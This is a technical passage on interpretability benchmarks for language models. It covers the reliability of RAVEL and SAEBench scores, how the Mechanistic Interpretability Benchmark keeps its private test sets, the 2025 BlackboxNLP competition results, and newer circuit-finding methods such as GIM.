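*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, includes a version of RAVEL that also trains a mask over the SAE's features and averages Cause and Iso. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the stability of the results by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The combined score averaged 0.706, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The standard deviation for Cause alone was 0.019, so two single runs would have to differ by about 0.075 for the difference to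 be meaningful. The errors in Cause and Iso must largely cancel out, presumably because a mask that swaps more features raises one and lowers the other.

The combined score was also one of only seven metrics, out of 34, that could reliably distinguish four similar SAE designs. By the Cause score alone, a different design ranked first with each of three training seeds. Chanin could not check whether either score tracks the true quality of an SAE, because that check used synthetic data and RAVEL needs a real language model to intervene on.

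Retraining an SAE adds variation to its score that rescoring the same SAE does not. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one SAE design averaged 0.717 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Even if a gap of 0.01 between two SAEs is real, it may be weak evidence about which design is better.

### A floor above zero

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) used these questions to test a method that does not need to be given the correct answers. The researcher lists the possible answers and specifies how a swap should change them, and the method reads the expected answer from the model. The method did worse than DAS on all three attributes in both models tested.

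Their comparison with a randomly chosen subspace is more informative. In Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google, the random subspace scored 50% for country and 61% for continent, averaged over layers. DAS scored 57% and 75%, which is only seven points better for country and 14 for continent. The random subspace scores this high because half of the test pairs are about an attribute that should stay the same, and a swap that does very little gets most of those right. Its score is probably higher for continent because two cities are often on the same continent.

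### Held-out combinations in image models

Image researchers held out combinations of attributes well before RAVEL. They call a representation disentangled if each of its numbers tracks a single factor, such as the shape or position of an object. A network with such a representation should handle a red square after seeing only blue squares and red circles. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) measured disentanglement on combinations excluded from training. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) removed images such as thick 7s and narrow 0s from a set of handwritten digits, and found that a network trained on the rest could still redraw them.

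Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, point out that the digit experiment didn't include less disentangled networks, which might have done just as well. They trained several kinds of variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and redraws it from them, and varied how disentangled those numbers were. They also made the held-out combinations progressively harder. For simple shapes that varied in five factors, they divided each factor into three ranges, giving 243 combinations, and left one out of training. In a harder test, they left out every square in the right half of the image but kept other shapes there. In the hardest, they left out every shape on the right.

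All the networks passed the first test and failed the other two, however disentangled they were. The first test is easy because the held-out images closely resemble images in the training set. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) considers the suggestion that earlier successes came from similarly easy tests.

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) found much the same when networks had to identify the factors instead of redrawing the image. They trained over 2,000 models using 17 approaches, and all of them did poorly on held-out combinations and values. For example, given an object larger than any in training, a model tended to predict a size from the training data. It usually got the other factors right, which is roughly what RAVEL's Iso score measures in language models. Researchers still disagree about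 whether disentanglement helps with new combinations, and *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites evidence on both sides.

Montero and colleagues gave the part of the network that draws the image the true value of every factor, so its input was perfectly disentangled, and it still couldn't draw a square on the right. Swapping Asia into the vector for Paris also creates a combination that the language model has probably never seen, a French city in Asia. A low score on RAVEL may therefore occur because the later layers can't process this combination correctly, even if the features are exactly right.

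## How does the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keep its test interventions private?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has a public test set, but its rankings depend on a second one that the hosts never release. Developers upload a finished explanation, and the hosts run the interventions and publish the score. By contrast, RAVEL's test pairs are public.

Mueller and colleagues built the benchmark because researchers had mostly tested new methods in their own ways, which made results hard to compare. It has two tracks, each with its own leaderboard. The circuit track scores methods for finding the components and connections a model needs for a task. The causal-variable track scores methods for finding the features that carry a particular variable, and its main metric is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

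### Tasks and models

Both tracks share four tasks. The first is indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the recipient's name. The second is addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits. The third is multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), with very easy questions whose answers are in the prompt. For example, the model is told that a box is brown and then asked what colour it is. The fourth, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), has the same four-choice format but uses real school science questions, in an Easy set and a Challenge set.

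Mueller and colleagues first checked how often each model got the right answer, because a model that can't do a task has no working mechanism to find. The table gives the results from their April 2025 preprint.

| Task | Examples in all splits | Llama-3.1 8B (%) | Gemma-2 2B (%) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (%) | GPT-2 Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 40,000 | 69 | 82 | 99 | 92 |
| Addition | About 75,000, with subtraction | 95 | 74 | 30 | 0 |
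| Subtraction | (as above) | 89 | 62 | 33 | 9 |
| MCQA | 260 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| ARC (Easy) | 5,000 | 93 | 79 | 73 | 3 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 2,500 | 79 | 59 | 58 | 3 |

GPT-2 Small is therefore useful only for IOI. Llama-3.1 8B, the largest of the four models, does worst on that task. It probably still works out who received the apple, but the models could output any word, and a sentence that ends in "gave an apple to" can continue with something other than a name.

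A model's accuracy also affects how many pairs are left for testing an alignment, because the benchmark drops a pair if the model gets either input wrong. If errors on the two inputs were independent, about 90% of addition pairs would remain for Llama-3.1 8B, but only 55% for Gemma-2 2B. The two models would then be tested on different pairs, and Gemma's would contain mostly sums that it tends to get right.

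Each input comes with fixed counterfactuals, so every method is tested on the same pairs. Otherwise, a developer could raise a method's score by choosing counterfactuals that suit it.

### What developers upload

Developers can download the training, validation and public test sets for each task. They have to make a submission to get a score on the private test set.

In the circuit track, developers upload either circuits or an importance score for each component or connection, from which the hosts can build circuits of different sizes. In the causal-variable track, developers upload a featurizer and its inverse, the indices of the features they think carry the variable, and the token where those features are found. They can do this for each layer of the model, as Mueller and colleagues explain on the project's website. Since developers can't see the private prompts, they have to give the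 token as a rule that works on any prompt, such as "the last token".

For example, a developer might submit a rotation of the hidden vector at layer 15, the inverse rotation, and the claim that the first 16 rotated coordinates at the last token encode the carry. The hosts test this claim with interchange interventions on private pairs of sums. They report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to the developer but never reveal the pairs.

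This procedure tests a finished alignment, so it can't show whether the method that produced it would succeed again with a different random seed. The hosts also have no direct way to check what data the developer trained on.

Developers may submit to the private test set up to twice a week, according to *Shared Task*, BlackboxNLP's web page for the open competition that Arad and colleagues describe. Each score reveals a little about the hidden data, so the weekly limit restricts how much developers can learn about it. The public test set has no such limit, so most of the trial and error should happen there.

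### How the circuit track scores a circuit

To test a circuit, the hosts keep its components at their values from the base input and set everything outside it to its values from the counterfactual input. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still favor the base input's answer.

Let $m$ be the difference between the scores (logits) that the model gives to the base's answer and to the counterfactual's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ is

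$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every component replaced. Suppose the full model prefers the base's answer by 4 and the empty circuit prefers the counterfactual's answer by 4. A circuit that prefers the base's answer by 2 then has a faithfulness of $(2+4)/(4+4)=0.75$.

Larger circuits usually do better, so a single faithfulness score says little about a method unless we also know the size of the circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, and combine the results in two ways. If $C_k$ is the method's circuit with a fraction $k$ of the connections, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

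$$\mathsf{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathsf{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

In practice, the benchmark joins the ten measurements with straight lines and computes the area. A high CPR means the method finds parts that help the model do the task. A CMD near zero means the method's circuits behave like the full model, including any mistakes it makes.

Some made-up cases show how the two scores behave:

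| Faithfulness of the method's circuits | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 at every size below the full model | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 up to 10% of connections, 1 from 20% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0 up to 0.5% of connections, 1 from 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 at 20% and 50% of connections, 1 at all other sizes | 1.12 | 0.12 |

A useless method can get a CMD of 0.75, so a score of 0.4 is less impressive than it may look. A circuit can also do better than the full model if it leaves out parts that push against the right answer, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

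Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. About 80% of the area comes from circuits with more than 20% of the connections, which are too big for anyone to read. A method that was perfect from 0.1% of connections upwards would beat the third case in the table by less than 0.01, even though its circuit would be a tenth the size.

Some methods select individual connections (edges), while others select whole components (nodes), such as attention heads. To compare them on one scale, the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, and a quarter of a component's neurons as a quarter of those connections. If an attention head has 100 outgoing connections and only five matter, a method that selects connections can select just those five, while one that selects components counts as selecting all 100.

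This may partly explain one of the main results, that circuits made of connections beat circuits made of components. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each part instead of making every swap. It worked better with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. A method that learns which connections to keep also did well.

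Methods that replaced a part's value with its counterfactual value did better than methods that used other replacements, such as the part's average value. This is partly expected, because the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to score circuits. These methods may not find better circuits by a different test.

Nobody knows the correct circuit for real language models, so the circuit track includes a fifth model that the team trained to contain a known circuit.

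### The causal variables, task by task

In the arithmetic task, the variable is the carry, which DAS did not convincingly find in Llama-3.1 8B. Half of the pairs flip the carry, and the other half are random.

In the multiple-choice tasks MCQA and ARC, the variables are the position of the right answer and the letter printed there. On MCQA, DAS averaged 94% across layers for one of these variables.

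Such an average can be low even for a perfect method. If a model computes the position first and then converts it to a letter, the early layers may not contain the letter, and the later layers may no longer use the position. The score at the best layer is more useful for judging whether the variable exists, although choosing that layer on test data inflates the score slightly.

ARC is a harder version of the same problem because the model has to know some science before it can choose the answer's position. Mueller and colleagues describe their study as the first causal study of how language models do this task. If the same features encode the answer's position in both tasks, that would be good evidence that the model has a general way of answering multiple-choice questions, but the benchmark scores each task separately.

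In the IOI task, a model could find the recipient using either which name occurs twice or where that name first occurred. In the sentence about Mary and John, the repeated name is John, who comes second in the opening clause. The model would give Mary whether it ruled out John or picked the name that came first.

To distinguish these, we can use a counterfactual that swaps the two names in the opening clause: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to". The repeated name is still John, but it now comes first. Swapping in the identity of the repeated name changes nothing, so the model should still predict Mary. If we swap in the position, the model should treat the first name as the repeated one and predict the second, which in the base sentence is John.

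A counterfactual that changed only the giver, from John to Mary, would not help distinguish the effect of the repeated name's identity from the effect of its position. It changes both, and swapping either one should make the model say John.

**RAVEL.** The causal-variable track also includes RAVEL's questions about cities, where a swap that does nothing already gets about 50%.

DAS was generally the best method across the tasks. Learning a mask over single neurons or principal components also worked well. SAE features were no better than neurons, except for continent in Gemma-2, and their results varied widely, from close to the best method to close to the worst.

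DAS scores higher than SAEs partly because it trains on the same kind of intervention that IIA measures, while SAEs do not. The comparison therefore shows that DAS is better at finding features for a variable someone has already named and labelled. It does not test how useful SAEs are for discovering variables nobody has thought of, which is one of the main reasons people train them.

The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer because the same kind of mask can select either. If SAEs separated the relevant concepts cleanly, selecting their features should have been easier than selecting neurons.

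### What the private test hides

The private test set hides the specific inputs and their counterfactuals. How much this protects the test depends on whether a developer could produce the same inputs another way, which varies a lot between tasks.

IOI has the strongest protection. According to the preprint, its private test uses new sentence templates, places, names and objects. An alignment that depended on "Mary" or on the store would therefore do poorly on it.

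Even here, the protection is incomplete, because Mueller and colleagues used only names that are a single token in every model they tested. Anyone can look up the models' vocabularies, list all such names and train a featurizer on them. The private names would then not be new to the featurizer, even though its developer had never seen the private sentences.

The possible arithmetic questions are even easier to list in full. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and the benchmark's data already cover the possible sums. A developer could train on every sum, in any wording. The hosts keep secret only which sums are in the private test and how they are paired, so a good private score can't rule out a lookup table of sums.

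The MCQA questions are synthetic, and developers can easily write more questions about the colours of objects. This could help, since 260 questions are not many to train on.

ARC has a different weakness, because its questions have been public since 2018. Someone could remove the questions that the benchmark has released from the full dataset and look for the private ones among the rest. They would still have to guess the counterfactuals, but the benchmark publishes the rules for making them. A developer who downloaded ARC for more training data could also include the private questions by accident.

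RAVEL seems to have no private test set. The benchmark's description of public and private tests covers the four shared tasks, and its list of splits includes none for RAVEL that are private. Huang and colleagues had already published the city data, including its test split. A RAVEL score on the leaderboard should therefore count as a public score unless the hosts have added new cities.

The counterfactual types are public for all the tasks. A developer who knows that the private IOI test may swap the two names can train on as many swapped names as they like. The private test can detect an alignment that works only on certain names, but not one that works only on the published counterfactual types.

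Training on new names or extra sums isn't necessarily cheating, since more varied data may well lead to a better alignment. But it makes the private score harder to interpret, because the featurizer may have trained on inputs that are missing from the benchmark's own training set but appear in the private test. Asking developers to state what data they used would help, as would using private inputs that nobody could list in advance.

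### How to read a gap between public and private scores

Mueller and colleagues published CPR and CMD scores for their own circuit methods on both the public and the private tests. At launch, outside developers had not yet had a chance to tune anything to the public test, so any difference between the public and private scores mostly reflects differences between the two sets of inputs rather than overfitting.

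In IOI, for example, the private sentences use other names, objects, places and wordings. A model may perform better on some of these than on others, which can change a circuit's score. The size of this change may also differ between methods, because a method that picks out a few attention heads has much less room to store names than a flexible featurizer does.

We can detect overfitting from repeated use by checking whether the gap between public and private scores grows. Suppose a method has a CMD of 0.05 on the public test and 0.08 on the private test at launch. If the best method after two years of submissions has 0.01 and 0.04, the gap is still 0.03, and the whole improvement carried over to the private test. If it instead has 0.01 and 0.07, the public score has improved by 0.04 but the private score by only 0.01, so three quarters of the apparent progress is specific to the public test.

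Even a growing gap could have another cause. If developers moved from simple methods to more flexible ones, the new methods might rely more on familiar names and so do worse on the private IOI sentences, even if people had rarely looked at the public scores. The private IOI test can't separate these explanations, because it differs from the public test in its contents as well as in its secrecy.

The hosts could solve this with a third test set of new private sentences made from the public names, objects and templates. A method that did worse on these than on the public test would have been tuned to particular sentences. A further drop on the private names would show that it depended on familiar names. Resubmitting the original methods from time to time would also help check that the hosts' own setup had not changed.

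Chance differences between the two test scores are also a problem, particularly for the small tasks. The table shows a rough 95% range for these differences, assuming that we divide each task's data equally between the four splits and that an alignment has a true IIA of 80% on both tests.

| Task | Separate questions per test | Gap that chance could produce (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MCQA | 65 | 14 |
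| ARC (Challenge) | 625 | 4 |
| ARC (Easy) | 1,250 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | About 3,100 | 2 |
| IOI | 10,000 | 1 |

The arithmetic row counts the six wordings of a sum as one question, since a model that can do a sum in one wording can usually do it in another. Giving each MCQA question several counterfactuals adds pairs but not questions. The real margins are wider for models that get many questions wrong, because the benchmark drops the pairs that contain those questions.

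On MCQA, a method could score ten points lower on the private test even without overfitting. Two methods with similar scores could also swap ranks. IOI has enough data to detect a small gap, but its gap is the hardest to explain. ARC and arithmetic may be better places to look for overfitting, as long as developers have not trained on the hidden questions.

Part of the chance difference affects every method alike. For example, if the private MCQA questions happen to be hard, all methods will tend to lose points on them. Subtracting the original gap in the launch scores removes much of this shared difference.

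### Changes between versions

All of these comparisons have to use the same version of the benchmark. The preprint and the version Mueller and colleagues published in the proceedings of a 2025 machine learning conference describe the same tasks and models but report different accuracies for the models on the public test.

| Model and task | April 2025 preprint (%) | Conference version (%) |
|---|---|---|
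| Gemma-2 2B, addition | 74 | 65 |
| Gemma-2 2B, subtraction | 62 | 43 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, addition | 30 | 37 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, subtraction | 33 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 69 | 71 |

The models had not changed, so the test data or the scoring method must have. Gemma's 19-point drop in subtraction is too large to be chance with thousands of questions. The drop also changes which pairs are left for testing alignments. By the same rough calculation as before, the share of Gemma's addition pairs remaining falls from 55% to 42%.

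Comparing a public score from the preprint with a private score from a later version could therefore show a gap unrelated to overfitting or secrecy. Leaderboard entries need a version number for the data, and the hosts should rescore older methods whenever the data change.

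## What did the first open competition on private counterfactuals find?

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, ran an open competition on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). It had two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding causal variables, and the organisers promised to score both on private test data. Teams could submit from mid-May to the start of August. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and one team entered two causal-variable methods. The best circuit method produced circuits that did the tasks better than the baseline's but resembled the full model no more closely. The largest gains on causal variables came on RAVEL's questions about cities, the one task that seems to have no private test set.

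The circuit teams described their methods in three papers that share the main title *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) and Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025). Turnout was even lower than the number of teams suggests, because two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, were on Nikankin's team, and eight of the nine people on the causal-variable team were also on Mondorf's.

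### Averaging several estimates

Most circuit methods score every connection in the model by importance and keep the highest-scoring ones. The benchmark's strongest baseline, attribution patching with integrated gradients, estimates these scores from gradients.

Mondorf and colleagues suspected that different estimates are biased towards different parts of the model, so combining them would cancel some of the errors. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that three versions of attribution patching give each connection. They also tried taking the highest score, which keeps a connection if any version scores it highly, and the lowest, which keeps it only if all three do. Averaging worked best.

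Their sequential ensemble uses a fast method to set the starting point for a slow one, edge pruning, which trains a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each connection. The team ranked the connections in each layer by the size of their attribution scores and turned the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each connection. They then trained the mask for 1,000 steps.

A trained mask shows how much a connection matters, but not whether it helps or hurts. The team therefore took each connection's sign from either the original attribution scores or the gradient of a performance measure with respect to the mask. The hybrid ensemble averages the signed mask with the three attribution scores.

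### Choosing connections more carefully

Nikankin and colleagues kept the attribution scores but changed how they built a circuit from them. They had noticed that some scores depend on which examples are used to calculate them. Across ten samples of the training data, the scores of 9.1% of the connections in GPT-2 Small changed sign on the task of naming the recipient (IOI), as did those of 6.5% of the connections in Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the easy multiple-choice task (MCQA).

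To filter out such connections, they drew ten new datasets from the training data with replacement (bootstrapping) and recomputed the scores on each. If a connection's ten scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they computed the interval

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}$$

and kept the connection only if the whole interval lay on one side of a threshold. This interval is narrower than it should be. The spread of the ten scores already estimates how uncertain the original score is, and dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about a third as wide. The filter probably lets through some connections whose sign is still in doubt.

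They also set a minimum share of helpful connections. With a budget of 1,000 connections and a ratio of 0.6, for example, they would first take the 600 with the highest positive scores, then the 400 remaining connections with the largest absolute scores.

Finally, they replaced the benchmark's greedy search, which starts at the output and works backwards, adding the best connection at each step. Suppose there is room for two connections. The greedy search will choose a component whose link to the output scores 5, even if its best input scores only 1, over a component whose link scores 4 but whose best input scores 10. Integer linear programming considers all the choices together. It sets $x_e$ to 1 for each connection $e$ in the circuit and 0 for the rest, and solves

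$$\max_x \sum_e a(e)\,x_e \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_e x_e \le k,$$

where $a(e)$ is the connection's score and $k$ is the budget. Further constraints make sure that the circuit has no dead ends and, if required, that it meets the minimum ratio.

This raised the total score of the chosen connections well above the total from greedy selection, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are poor estimates of importance. If so, choosing connections with a higher total score won't help much.

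### Isolating whole paths

A connection can belong to many paths through the model, so changing it affects all of them. Brunello and colleagues instead score entire paths from the input to the output. They adjust the values passed along one path to remove its effect, or to replace it with the effect the path would have if the model were given the counterfactual input, without changing other paths that share some of its connections. On GPT-2 Small, they recovered the circuit that earlier researchers had found for IOI.

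### Private scores for circuits

All three teams entered the same three combinations of model and task. Each cell in the table gives the private score for how well the circuits do the task (CPR, higher is better), then the score for how far they depart from the full model's behaviour (CMD, lower is better).

| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (attribution patching with integrated gradients) | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
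| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Isolating path effects | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The hybrid ensemble has the best CPR in every column, though the parallel ensemble ties with it on Qwen's IOI. Its average gain over the baseline was 0.24 on the private tests and 0.21 on the public ones, so there is no sign here that the team overfitted to the public data. The IOI gains also persisted when the names and objects were changed.

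On CMD, the hybrid ensemble did slightly worse than the baseline on both IOI tests and slightly better on MCQA. On GPT-2 Small, the baseline's circuits already did better than the full model on average, so raising CPR from 1.89 to 2.43 moves the circuits further from the model's own behaviour. The increase may be useful for finding the parts that help with a task, but it isn't progress in explaining what the model does.

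Several entries did worse than the baseline on CPR too. The parallel ensemble lost 0.36 on MCQA, which cancelled its gains on IOI and left its average at 1.59, the same as the baseline's. Isolating path effects scored near the top on GPT-2 Small but nearly failed on Qwen, where its IOI score of 0.35 was not far above the 0.28 that random circuits get on the public test.

Arad and colleagues' published results list Brunello and colleagues' CMD of 0.54 under arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, but Brunello and colleagues tested only IOI and MCQA, on GPT-2 Small and Qwen. The score almost certainly belongs under MCQA in Qwen, where their CPR score appears.

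### Public baselines beside private scores

A bigger problem with the published comparison is that the baseline rows seem to be public scores, although Arad and colleagues label all their circuit scores as private. They give CPRs of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16 for the baseline in the table above. Mondorf and colleagues list the same figures as public scores, copied from the benchmark's original paper, and give 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15 as the private scores.

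The differences between the public and private baselines are small, but some of the gains were small too. The edge selection of Nikankin and colleagues appears to improve CPR over the public baseline on both IOI tests, but it only ties the private baseline on GPT-2 Small and does slightly worse on Qwen. It does not beat the private baseline on either score in any of the three columns, although Arad and colleagues single out its CMD scores as especially strong. The hybrid ensemble seems to halve the public baseline's CMD on MCQA, from 0.08 to 0.04, but the private baseline was already 0.05.

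Nikankin's team also entered six combinations that Mondorf's did not, so we can compare these only with the public baseline. Their CPR for IOI was 2.39 in Llama-3.1 8B, above the baseline's 2.08, but 3.01 in Gemma-2 2B, below the baseline's 3.20. Their worst result was on MCQA in Llama-3.1 8B, where their CMD was 0.45 and the baseline's was 0.14. The choice of baseline alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

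Comparing scores across papers is risky, even on public test sets. Nikankin and colleagues got a CPR of 2.49 on the public IOI test for GPT-2 Small, using attribution patching with integrated gradients and the greedy search. The benchmark's original paper reports 1.85 for what should be much the same method. The 0.64 difference is larger than any gain over the baseline in the table of private test results. Mondorf and colleagues also could not reproduce the public baselines exactly.

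The edge-selection team reported a score of 2.51 for its own method on the public test, but the private score was 1.89, a drop of 0.62. The baseline fell by almost as much, from 2.49 in the team's own runs to 1.89 on the private leaderboard, so most of the drop probably comes from a difference in set-up rather than overfitting.

### Fifty questions and many empty cells

MCQA has only 50 questions in each test set, which makes its rankings unstable. The parallel and sequential ensembles tied on the public test with a CPR of 0.99, but scored 0.79 and 1.16 respectively on the private one. We can't tell from these scores which is better at finding circuits for the task.

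Choosing settings is just as hard, because the validation set also has 50 questions. For MCQA in Gemma-2 2B, Nikankin and colleagues chose a ratio that lowered CMD from 0.123 to 0.105 on the validation set but raised it from 0.088 to 0.091 on the public test. Their method improved CMD in four of the six combinations they ran on the public test, but by less than 0.003 each time, and the two losses together outweighed the four gains.

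The IOI tests have 1,000 sentences each, instead of the 10,000 that an even division of the data would give. If an alignment has a true IIA of 80%, chance alone could produce a gap between its public and private scores of three or four percentage points on IOI and about 16 on MCQA.

The results are also too sparse for an overall ranking. The published CPR table has five rows for the teams' methods and eleven combinations of model and task, but only 21 of the 55 cells contain a score. No team submitted results for Llama-3.1 8B on ARC's science questions. All the teams can be compared on only three combinations, two of which use the same task. BlackboxNLP allowed partial entries, and Arad and colleagues note that a gap may reflect limited memory or too little computing time before the deadline, so a missing score isn't evidence that a method fails.

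### Two additions to DAS

Both entries on the causal-variable track extend distributed alignment search (DAS). The simpler one, the orthogonal projection, passes the features through tanh, which maps every value to between −1 and 1. For example, 1 becomes 0.76 and 3 becomes 0.995, and very large values come out almost the same as moderately large ones.

The other adds a small neural network at the stage where training mixes the base and counterfactual features. It replaces a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with

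$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\tanh\!\big(W_d\,\mathrm{GeLU}(W_u\mathbf{x})\big),$$

where $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices and GeLU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values. According to Arad and colleagues, the network is active only during training. If so, it influences which features training finds but plays no part in the final test.

The table gives the IIA averaged over layers and counterfactual types, with the best layer in brackets. A dash means the team did not enter the method.

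| Variable and model | DAS (%) | With tanh (%) | With the small network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama-3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 8B | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Answer's letter, Llama-3.1 8B | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Answer's position, Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
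| Answer's letter, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Answer's position, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

The gains on RAVEL are large. The score on country rose from 58% to 70%, which more than doubles its distance above RAVEL's floor of about 50%. With 1,000 test examples, a 12-point gain is far more than chance would explain. The two methods scored within a point of each other on all three attributes, which suggests that most of the gain came from tanh and little from the network.

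The score for the carry did not improve. This weakly supports the suspicion that the model has no carry, since a more flexible way of training might have helped if DAS had been failing to find one. On MCQA, the gains were between zero and four points, and four points is two questions out of 50. Some of these scores had little room to rise. In Llama-3.1 8B, for example, even copying the whole hidden vector gets the letter right 100% of the time at the best layer.

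It is unclear whether these scores come from public or private test data. BlackboxNLP's rules specified private data for both tracks, but Arad and colleagues say only that their circuit results used it, and don't say the same of their causal-variable results. Since RAVEL seems to have no private test set, the gain on country is best read as a result on public data.

The largest improvement thus came on the task with the weakest protection, but this doesn't show that the team overfitted. The improvement could also reflect RAVEL's larger training set, which has 100,000 examples compared with 110 for MCQA, or the difficulty of separating its attributes, which leaves plenty of room for a better method to improve. Settling whether the team overfitted would require testing on new cities that nobody had seen. Arad and colleagues also want further controls, because a flexible featurizer may itself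 learn to produce the variable.

### Later scores on the benchmark

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, but the main results published since then do not use the private tests. The largest gains on circuits come from Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, who used the public test set. Attribution patching estimates the importance of a connection from component $i$ to component $j$ as

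$$I_{ij}=(a_i-\tilde{a}_i)\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j},$$

where $a_i$ and $\tilde{a}_i$ are the outputs of component $i$ on the base and counterfactual inputs, $h_j$ is the input to component $j$, and $z$ is the model's output. The gradient measures what happens when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. Edin and colleagues argue that this often makes important parts look unimportant, because other parts compensate.

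For example, suppose an attention head splits its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. If we remove one, the head shifts all its attention to the other and the output doesn't change. Each token appears useless, although removing both would change the output. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), spreads attention more evenly over the tokens when it computes the gradient, which stops the shift in attention from cancelling each token's effect.

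GIM makes two other corrections. Models rescale each hidden vector by its overall size, so removing one component makes the others count for more. GIM ignores this effect by treating the scaling factor as fixed. It also halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 produces the quantities 12 and 15, setting the input to zero reduces their product by 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a reduction of 360.

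Averaged over eleven combinations of model and task, GIM's CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the competition's baseline. GIM also did better than the hybrid ensemble's public scores on the three combinations they share, though only by 0.01 on GPT-2 Small. On MCQA with Qwen, GIM scored 2.47 and the hybrid ensemble scored 1.22. That test has just 50 questions, but GIM also improved on the baseline for the other two models tested on MCQA and for both sets of ARC questions.

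These are public scores, but tuning to the test data is less of a concern than usual because Edin and colleagues chose GIM's main setting, which controls how evenly it spreads attention, using fact-checking and hate speech data from outside the benchmark. GIM's CMD, like that of the ensembles, was about the same as the baseline's. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is mainly better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones, which matters for CPR but not for CMD, because CMD ranks connections by the size of their scores and ignores the signs.

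On the causal-variable track, *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests MFA, an unsupervised method that describes hidden vectors by their local geometry. As with SAEs, a trained mask then selects the features for each variable. On answer position in MCQA and the three RAVEL attributes, MFA consistently outperformed the other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with supervised ones. These are validation scores, so they are not directly comparable to the leaderboard's test scores.

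The call for papers for the next BlackboxNLP, held with a conference in Budapest in October 2026, did not announce a new round of the competition (BlackboxNLP, 2026). The organisers instead invited researchers to reproduce established interpretability results, with random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other datasets and models. One reason they gave was that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

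## Do explanations hold when the kind of counterfactual changes?

The private tests in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark contain new inputs, but developers know the rules for making the counterfactuals. An explanation that passes could still fail on counterfactuals made by different rules. Researchers have tested several explanations on other kinds of prompts, pairs and interventions. Some alignments transferred almost perfectly, while several well-known circuits did badly. In other cases, the model seems to have solved the task differently on the new inputs, which makes it harder to tell whether the original explanation was wrong.

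### Explanations that transferred

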